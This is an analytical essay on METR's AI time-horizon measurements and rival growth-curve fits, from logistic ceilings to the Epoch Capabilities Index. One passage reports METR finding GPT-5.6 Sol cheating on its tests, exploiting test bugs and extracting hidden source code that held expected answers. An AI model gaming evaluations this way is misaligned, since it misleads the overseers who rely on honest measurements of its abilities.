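The first row hardly changes, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old values. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different quantities.

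The later the starting date, the shorter the doubling time. On a logarithmic axis the series therefore curves upwards, whereas a logistic curve flattens from the start. The upward curve could reflect superexponential growth or a single speed-up around 2024. METR's paper suggests a possible cause of a single speed-up. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row, which may have produced a one-time gain that would fade once they had made the easy improvements. The 89-day figure is the weakest of the three because it uses the fewest models and a starting date that researchers chose after seeing the data.

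In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first stage of its method, where a penalty on large values of β had made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. The mistake had overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and the correction cut them by up to 20%. It had understated the horizons of the weakest models. The doubling times METR published in January are therefore probably a little too short.

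In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) describes this correction and examines other choices METR could reasonably have made. Barry focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes.

Surprisingly, failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When Barry counted all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve assigns a very low probability to failure on a very easy task, so when such failures occur, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

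The choice of tasks also affected the estimate. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them in every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

Errors in task length are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings lie within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Because both are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on all the tasks and to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones alone.

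The drop from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress at the 131-day rate. That is a small error in a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, but it matters more for the shape of the curve. Barry found that errors in task length had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting them would lower only the end of the series, where an exponential and a logistic start to differ. Barry stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain and that most of the alternative estimates stay within METR's published intervals.

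### Four growth curves through the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits the task results and the growth curve together instead of in two stages. In its statistical model, a task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Each AI model's ability corresponds to the logarithm of its horizon.

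Moss fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve means superexponential growth, and a power law allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential. The fourth is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when the horizon would reach one working month and 125 years. Moss took the 125-year milestone from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could automate coding.

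| Growth of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
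| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Among the three shapes without a ceiling, the average date for a one-month horizon varies by ten months, and the date for a 125-year horizon varies by two and a half years. Each interval is narrow because it is calculated as if its shape were correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which shape is right. The straight-line model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's figure for models since 2023.

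The S-curve's forecast is the least trustworthy of the four. A ceiling is hard to estimate from a rising trend, so the prediction that AI will almost never reach a one-month horizon may depend heavily on Moss's prior assumptions, and Moss did not test how much the results depended on them. Similarly, when Moss fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, the data contained no information about that date, so the estimate stayed where the prior assumptions had put it. The S-curve's ceiling is on ability, and hence on the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has a ceiling on the horizon in minutes.

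Moss compared the four shapes by how well each predicted individual task results left out of the fit, which is little help in choosing between forecasts. A METR researcher commented on the post that the series goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole record best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, they still scored about the same, although none followed the kink where growth speeds up.

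### Do all doublings mean the same?

On METR's logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems by replacing the assumption with a flexible curve estimated from the data.

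The curve relating task difficulty to task length was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, so raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On held-out tasks, the new statistical models predicted success better than METR's method on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The new horizon estimates for some of those systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

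The flat stretch could create a false acceleration, because a model whose ability rises steadily would cross it quickly and the chart would show several fast doublings. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that this did not distort METR's line much. They estimated each system's ability directly from all its successes and failures, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

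METR's time horizon could become misleading as AI improves, because no task in the collection is longer than 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty grows with length beyond that. Steady progress will look like a sudden acceleration if a 200-hour task is barely harder for AI than a 50-hour one, or like a plateau if difficulty jumps somewhere above 30 hours.

### When the hard tasks run out

METR needs many tasks near the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and some that the model usually fails, to estimate that length. By early 2026 it had too few such tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged collection "nearly saturated". METR had measured the lengths of only five of the collection's 31 tasks of eight hours or more by timing people.

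In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and according to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer that trained its models on similar problems could raise their horizons, even unintentionally. One commenter accepted that the measurements were noisy but thought the exponential growth itself was hard to dispute.

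Another forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although the later model is obviously more capable. But overlapping intervals can exaggerate the uncertainty of a comparison. Both models faced largely the same tasks, so they share much of the error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. The complaint is stronger when the question is whether growth sped up or slowed down over a few months.

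*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours only weeks later, she judged that forecast much too low, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

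METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This limit can hide a slowdown or an acceleration. Suppose the longest horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. Nine months later it would be about 32 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 51 hours if every 131 days, and 102 hours if every 89 days. If growth had levelled off instead, it might be 20 hours. In all four cases, METR's tasks could show only that the horizon was above 16 hours.

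If analysts enter a model's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" as 16, the series gets an artificial plateau, and a fitted logistic curve will have a ceiling near 16 hours. If they instead extend the model's success curve beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of that curve. Leaving the model out avoids both errors but removes the most recent evidence.

Cheating is a second difficulty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

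An analyst can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or drop it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on this choice. With few long tasks, reclassifying a handful of runs can move the 50% point a long way. None of the three treatments is clearly right, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

METR has since drawn on other evidence. To judge whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly accelerate the company's AI research, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities in September on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

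In November 2026 METR published a report based on Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

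This is the best recent evidence against a bend, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the data that METR considered most useful. METR added that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

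### The 50% bar and the realism of the tasks

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object to the 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker. The rate is an average across tasks, not a model's chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR uses 50% mainly because higher rates are hard to measure. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

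The choice of success threshold affects a model's estimated time horizon more than the trend's growth rate. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR's 2025 data fit this pattern, with doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. With a fivefold gap, models reach a given horizon at 80% 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months, later than at 50%. Barry found that a version of the formula with one shared β predicted held-out tasks better than one with a separate β for each model.

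Moss initially argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR had reported a horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss calculated 0.8 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, since it uses every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that the gap had disappeared.

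Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR Graph* (2026) also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which is harder to answer. METR's collection includes only tasks that are self-contained and can be scored automatically, and most work is neither. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others, and their average score was 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points at a given task length.

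Human times also depend on which people METR asks. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. If METR used the maintainers' times, every horizon would be much shorter. In a January note (METR, 2026), Kwa warns against the common mistakes of taking the horizon for the length of time an AI can work on its own and overstating the precision of the measurements.

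METR's main defence is that these problems lower the horizon without changing its rate of growth. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half of METR's tasks. This supports METR's claim for its own tasks, but the messiest of them scored only 8 out of 16 for messiness, so the comparison does not cover tasks as messy as ordinary work.

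### Growth on companies' real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it exaggerate what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI, in which horizons are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest and the gap is widening. He says that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Naam does not accuse METR of bad faith and acknowledges that it has been working to make its tests more realistic.

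iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for success rates on real research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The last two rows of the table are a rough check, calculated by applying METR's first-stage formula to those rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each group on a logarithmic scale.

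| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures support Naam about the level of the time horizon. In March, the implied 50% horizon was less than a tenth of the 12 hours that METR had measured for Opus 4.6 a month earlier, although Opus 4.6 is another company's model. One would expect a large gap from METR's own findings, since messy tasks are harder for AI and METR's timings came from people who did not know the code.

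The estimated growth depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. The implied 50% horizon rose by 1.4 doublings in seven or eight months, a doubling time of five to six months. That is slower than METR's 131 days but faster than its long-run 196 days. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved, in line with Naam's claim. Success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the fitted curve shallower and kept the 80% horizon low. So β may not stay constant on real work, and METR's argument that the choice of success rate does not affect the trend may fail there. But the 80% figures extrapolate from tasks of two hours or more down to about 15 minutes, so they are much less reliable than the 50% figures.

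OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given AI different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the figures understate progress. AI succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. If staff moved a fifth of their requests from the first kind of work to the second, the overall success rate would fall by about 11 points even if the models stayed the same.

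## A logistic fit to METR's data and the models released afterwards

The most explicit claim that METR's series has begun to level off comes from Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, they fitted a logistic curve to METR's results and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. By May 2026, METR had published time horizons several times higher than the curve's upper limit.

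### A curve fitted in minutes

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that set the frontier when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. Their curve is

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is a model's 50% horizon in minutes, d is its release date, and σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x) is the standard logistic function. The parameter γ is the ceiling, and the inflection point is the date on which δ₁d + δ₂ equals zero. They fitted it to the minutes by least squares. The mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

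The comparison gives the logistic an advantage, because that curve has an extra parameter and is fitted by minimising the same error used to compare the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that all their figures are in-sample because the dataset is so small, and that they wanted to locate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately. But a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so an estimate of that point is also a forecast of where growth will level off.

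### Four models account for most of the difference

The table compares METR's horizons on its original tasks with approximate reconstructions of the two curves. The reconstructed curves have mean squared errors of about 355 and 31, close to the published figures.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
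| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 39 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 51 | 62 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 61 | 82 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | 82 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 90 | 130 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 | 130 | 166 |

The last four models contribute about 95% of the exponential's squared error, and all four did better than it predicted. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* makes the same observation about METR's seven-month trend, which these models beat by one to three months. The exponential's large error therefore comes from growth faster than the long-run trend, so it does little to support the conclusion that growth is about to stop.

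The logistic fits those models by climbing steeply and then slowing, and the slowdown depends heavily on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That model's horizon was only 17% longer than that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. At that pace, the horizon would take more than a year to double. METR still called the model an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. Both readings are defensible, because the model was well above METR's long-run line but only a small improvement on GPT-5.

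One small gain is weak evidence of a bend because the measurements are so imprecise. In January 2026 METR revised its estimate of the model's horizon from 162 to 173 minutes, with a 95% interval from 81 to 411. All four models also have horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had few tasks.

The logistic matches recent models closely but fits the earlier ones poorly. To climb as steeply as it does in 2025, it has to start with a doubling time of less than three months. As a result, it puts GPT-4's horizon at about 16 seconds instead of more than five minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds. These errors hardly affect a curve fitted to horizons in minutes, since none is larger than seven or eight minutes. The curve in effect describes 2024 and 2025, even though its data go back to 2019.

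### The ceiling and the models that passed it

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the models released on either side of that point give an estimate of the ceiling. o3 came out on 16 April 2025 with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 on 9 July with a horizon of 109 minutes. A straight line between them passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, the date of the inflection point, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes. The reconstructed logistic gives almost the same ceiling, 208 minutes.

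Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level when the preprint appeared. Anthropic released it in November 2025, within a week of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR reported its horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes in a note dated 22 January 2026. With this one model added to the fit in minutes, the inflection point no longer falls in the past. An exponential that doubles every four to five months then matches the data better than logistic curves with ceilings of five to ten hours.

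Two later Anthropic models left the ceiling much further behind.

| Model | Measured horizon (minutes) | Logistic forecast | Forecast of the exponential fitted to the same 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 on the original tasks, 320 on the revised tasks | about 170 | about 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 on the revised tasks | about 180 | about 170 |
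| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | at least 960 on the revised tasks | about 190 | about 210 |

Opus 4.5 alone does not rule out the fit, since METR's intervals for it begin at 110 minutes on the original tasks and 170 on the revised ones, both below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the fit, because even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is more than 50% above the ceiling.

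The change of tasks does not explain the gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55, the larger of these factors, would still leave 464 minutes, more than twice the ceiling. Barry's analysis for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizon by only 10% to 15%. Barry's rough correction for errors in task length, applied to the private tasks alone, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, still more than 50% above the ceiling.

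Leaving out the public tasks also answers part of a complaint in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The article reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's tasks, have public solutions that models have probably seen in training. Memorizing those solutions could have lengthened the newest models' horizons, but the horizons make the same jump past the ceiling on the private tasks alone.

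Ge and colleagues also allow that growth might be linear instead of levelling off. A straight line from o1 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rises by about 11 minutes a month and reaches a horizon of about 190 minutes in February 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was nearly four times as long.

METR's long-run exponential did badly too. For Opus 4.5 it was further from the measured value than the logistic, and for Opus 4.6 it was too low by a factor of four. But the exponential reaches Opus 4.6's 719 minutes in about March 2027, 13 or 14 months after the model arrived, while the logistic never reaches that level. The later models therefore count strongly against a plateau at three and a half hours, and they also count against a doubling time that has stayed constant since 2019.

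### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues accept that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, so they add a second model to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. It divides AI capability into a base component, which comes from model size, training data and ordinary post-training, and a reasoning component. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 series, which began in September 2024, made it standard to train models specifically for this.

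For a reasoning model, the horizon is

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

where b and r are logistic functions of the release date d, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For other models, the bracket equals 1. Multiplication means that better reasoning helps a strong base model more than a weak one. Ge and colleagues think base ability grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive, after which reasoning kept the total rising.

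They fitted this model to METR's individual passes and failures rather than to the horizons. The base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024. The reasoning component was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the single logistic curve's. They also tried exponential functions and flexible curves called splines for b and r.

| Curve | Mean squared error in minutes | What the fit optimises |
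|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | Horizons in minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | Passes and failures |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | Logarithms of the horizons |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 511.80 | Passes and failures |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | Passes and failures |

Ge and colleagues take the gap between the second row and the last as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible than exponential growth within their model. The table is weak evidence for this. With γ₂ close to zero, the version with two exponentials becomes METR's exponential, so it could match METR's error of 339.93. Its error is eight times as large because it was fitted to a different objective. A ranking by squared error in minutes therefore depends partly on the estimation method, and Ge and colleagues concede that such comparisons are not fair.

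The dates of the two inflection points are also based on little data. The last frontier model in the dataset that certainly lacked trained reasoning, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 22 October 2024, a month before the estimated inflection point of the base component. After that, almost all the data reflect base ability and reasoning combined. The estimated inflection point for reasoning is more than six months after the last model in the dataset, so it has the same difficulty as any estimate made while a trend is still rising.

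The training compute of the best-performing models grew slowly after GPT-4, which gives some independent support to the idea that growth in base ability slowed. But b and r depend only on the release date, so the model does not test whether the cost of scaling caused a slowdown or whether improvements from reasoning methods are running out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found better evidence for separating reasoning models from non-reasoning ones. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to measures of progress since 2023, including the logarithm of METR's revised horizons, and scored each curve on how well it predicted the six months after the data used to fit it. Across METR's horizons and two other measures, separate straight lines for the two groups predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then a trend two to three times as steep.

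Like Ge and colleagues, Epoch found that reasoning changed the trend, but the faster trend continued in the data available in April 2026. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. None of its eight candidate curves was a logistic, so it did not test for a ceiling. Epoch also warns that the three measures cover mainly programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and use them for reinforcement learning.

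### What later data say about the second model

The second model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The data for the forecast came from METR's plot, which, according to Nguyen and Fithian, ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May. The plot therefore stops before the two curves separate and cannot show whether growth slowed in the summer of 2026.

The level of the forecast is easier to check. Both curves forecast a horizon of around three hours for February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. The second model can fit such a jump only with different parameters, which would probably also move its inflection points.

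The horizon's ceiling is uncertain, but it has an upper limit. By June 2026 the base component is past half its maximum and the reasoning component has reached half, so each can at most double afterwards and the horizon can at most quadruple. METR's exponential gives a horizon of a little under five hours in early July 2026, so the ceiling must be below about 19 hours. It would be nearer ten hours if base ability had almost stopped improving by then. Mythos Preview's lower bound of 16 hours is above ten hours but below 19.

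Evidence from after July 2026 comes from other measures. METR's November analysis of Anthropic's internal data found faster improvement, which does not fit a slowdown that began in June, but the analysis uses a different scale and outsiders cannot verify it. The second model was wrong about the level of the horizon, but its forecast of a slowdown in mid-2026 remains mostly untested on METR's measure.

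### Why a product of logistic curves slows down

The paper also contains a theorem about technologies that multiply one another's effects. Suppose k such technologies each follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1. Their inflection points come at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where the gap α is at least 2. Let f(x) be the product of the k curves at time x. The theorem divides the growth of f into three phases.

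Before time 0, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), because all k curves are still rising exponentially. Between time 0 and the last inflection point,

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1. The proof approximates each logistic curve by an exponential before its inflection point and by 1 afterwards. It then shows that this approximation never multiplies f by more than a fixed factor.

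The growth rate in the middle phase, which is the slope of ln f, is k − x/α, so it falls steadily from k to zero as one curve after another levels off. The table shows the exact growth rate for three curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Growth rate of the product | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
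| 16 | 0.02 | 38 |

Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential growth with a shrinking base, and say that the three phases are consistent with METR's data. The shrinking base is hard to reconcile with those data, because METR's doubling time shortened after 2024. On a logarithmic axis, every logistic curve slows from the start, so the doubling time of any product of logistic curves can only lengthen.

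In the theorem, reasoning also contributes to growth from the start. A logistic curve far below its inflection point already grows at its full exponential rate, so a technology that nobody has invented yet speeds up the product as much as one in wide use. The fitted model avoids this problem because of the 1 in its bracket. While γ₂·r is small, the bracket stays close to 1 and adds almost nothing to growth. It adds more as γ₂·r increases, then stops once r nears its ceiling. The fitted model can therefore accelerate before it levels off, but the theorem does not cover it.

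In the same algebra, a new technology could restart growth by adding another bracket, which rises from 1 to some higher value. If every new technology eventually multiplied the horizon by ten, and one arrived every 23 months, the horizon would double every seven months on average for as long as they kept coming. In Alexander's example of the air-speed record, successive types of engine kept the record rising after each earlier type had reached its limit, until nobody was willing to pay for the next one.

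Ge and colleagues accept this reply and suggest reading METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They think the main question is whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning, which they leave to people with technical knowledge of the field. That is a sensible way to frame the disagreement, but it makes the curve fitting much less important.

### Reactions and the conference version

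The best-known criticism is on Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander reproduces a chart by the online commentator Tenobrus. The chart plots the next model released after the analysis, which lies far above the preprint's logistic curve. Alexander argues that exponential growth does eventually end, but "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". The fit is a good example of how early logistic fits tend to place the inflection point near the present.

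Alexander is less fair when he says that the team predicted "the likely future trajectory". Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their curve as an alternative worth considering. He also discusses only the single logistic and does not mention that METR's long-run exponential was too low as well. One failed fit shows how badly a curve can forecast even when it closely matches the data it was fitted to, but it does not show how long the exponential will hold.

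He asks people who predict a plateau to explain the process behind it. The second model partly does so because it specifies what slowed and what took over, but it leaves out the calculations he wants, such as how fast data centres grow and how fast algorithms improve.

Ge and colleagues do not appear to have answered Alexander publicly, though the preprint does say that researchers should assess which models forecast best as more data arrive. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted a later version as a position paper for 2026. The title changed from a question, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? A Competing Hypothesis*, to a denial, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The later version's abstract still says that the inflection point has passed and that the aim is not a rigorous forecast. The main addition is a call for more rigorous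 ways to evaluate AI forecasts and for better academic discussion of them.

The new title is stronger than the preprint's argument supports, since the preprint argued that the data could not rule out exponential growth. The title could still be literally true if the doubling time is shrinking, because growth would then be faster than exponential, but the paper does not give this reason.

Other sceptics use different data. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises charts in which Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, fitted exponentials to scores on four tests where the maximum is 100%. On one of them, GDPval, which compares AI with human experts on work tasks, the exponential would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. The objection is correct, but scores on bounded tests cannot support the further conclusion that AI itself is improving logistically.

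Splained also suggests that METR's horizons may be growing because developers let AI systems run for longer. That could well be part of the cause, since METR's measure ignores the time the AI takes. Longer runs would matter for a forecast, because they cost more money and could reach a limit, but they do not show that growth has begun to slow.

Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall both require a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement in ability, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. In the dispute over METR's data, for example, Ge and colleagues found their inflection point of June 2025 on a scale of minutes, but on METR's logarithmic scale the same months are in the steepest part of the record.

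## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests to try to place AI models on one scale of general capability. The best score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while METR's time horizon rose exponentially over the same period. Both measures track much the same progress, so the disagreement over whether capability grows linearly, exponentially or logistically is partly about which scale to use.

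### How many tests become one number

Most tests are too easy or too hard for most models, and two models released years apart may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this with a version of item response theory. They assume that a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the standard logistic function, C the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and α the test's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

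The formula can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model 88%, which puts the newer model 2 units ahead. On the harder one, the newer model scores 27% and the newest 73%, which puts the newest another 2 units ahead. The newest model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one.

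Ho and colleagues applied this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't bias the results towards a straight line or any other path over time.

A single number leaves out what each developer's models are especially good at. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. The index also depends on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues used each test's average score rather than its individual questions, so splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, lists five groups of tests behind the index: coding, mathematics,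 agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), knowledge and writing.

### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI changed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

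GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19% above it on the second. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on where zero is set. Ratios between gaps, however, are the same on both scales. For example, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.2 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on either one. A trend that is linear on one scale is therefore linear on the other, and a doubling of its pace is a doubling on both. But the index cannot show exponential growth in the strict sense, because moving the zero changes every growth factor.

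### The corner in the trend

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the public index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* then tested whether the pace had changed. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a record. It compared one straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and kept the one with the smallest squared error.

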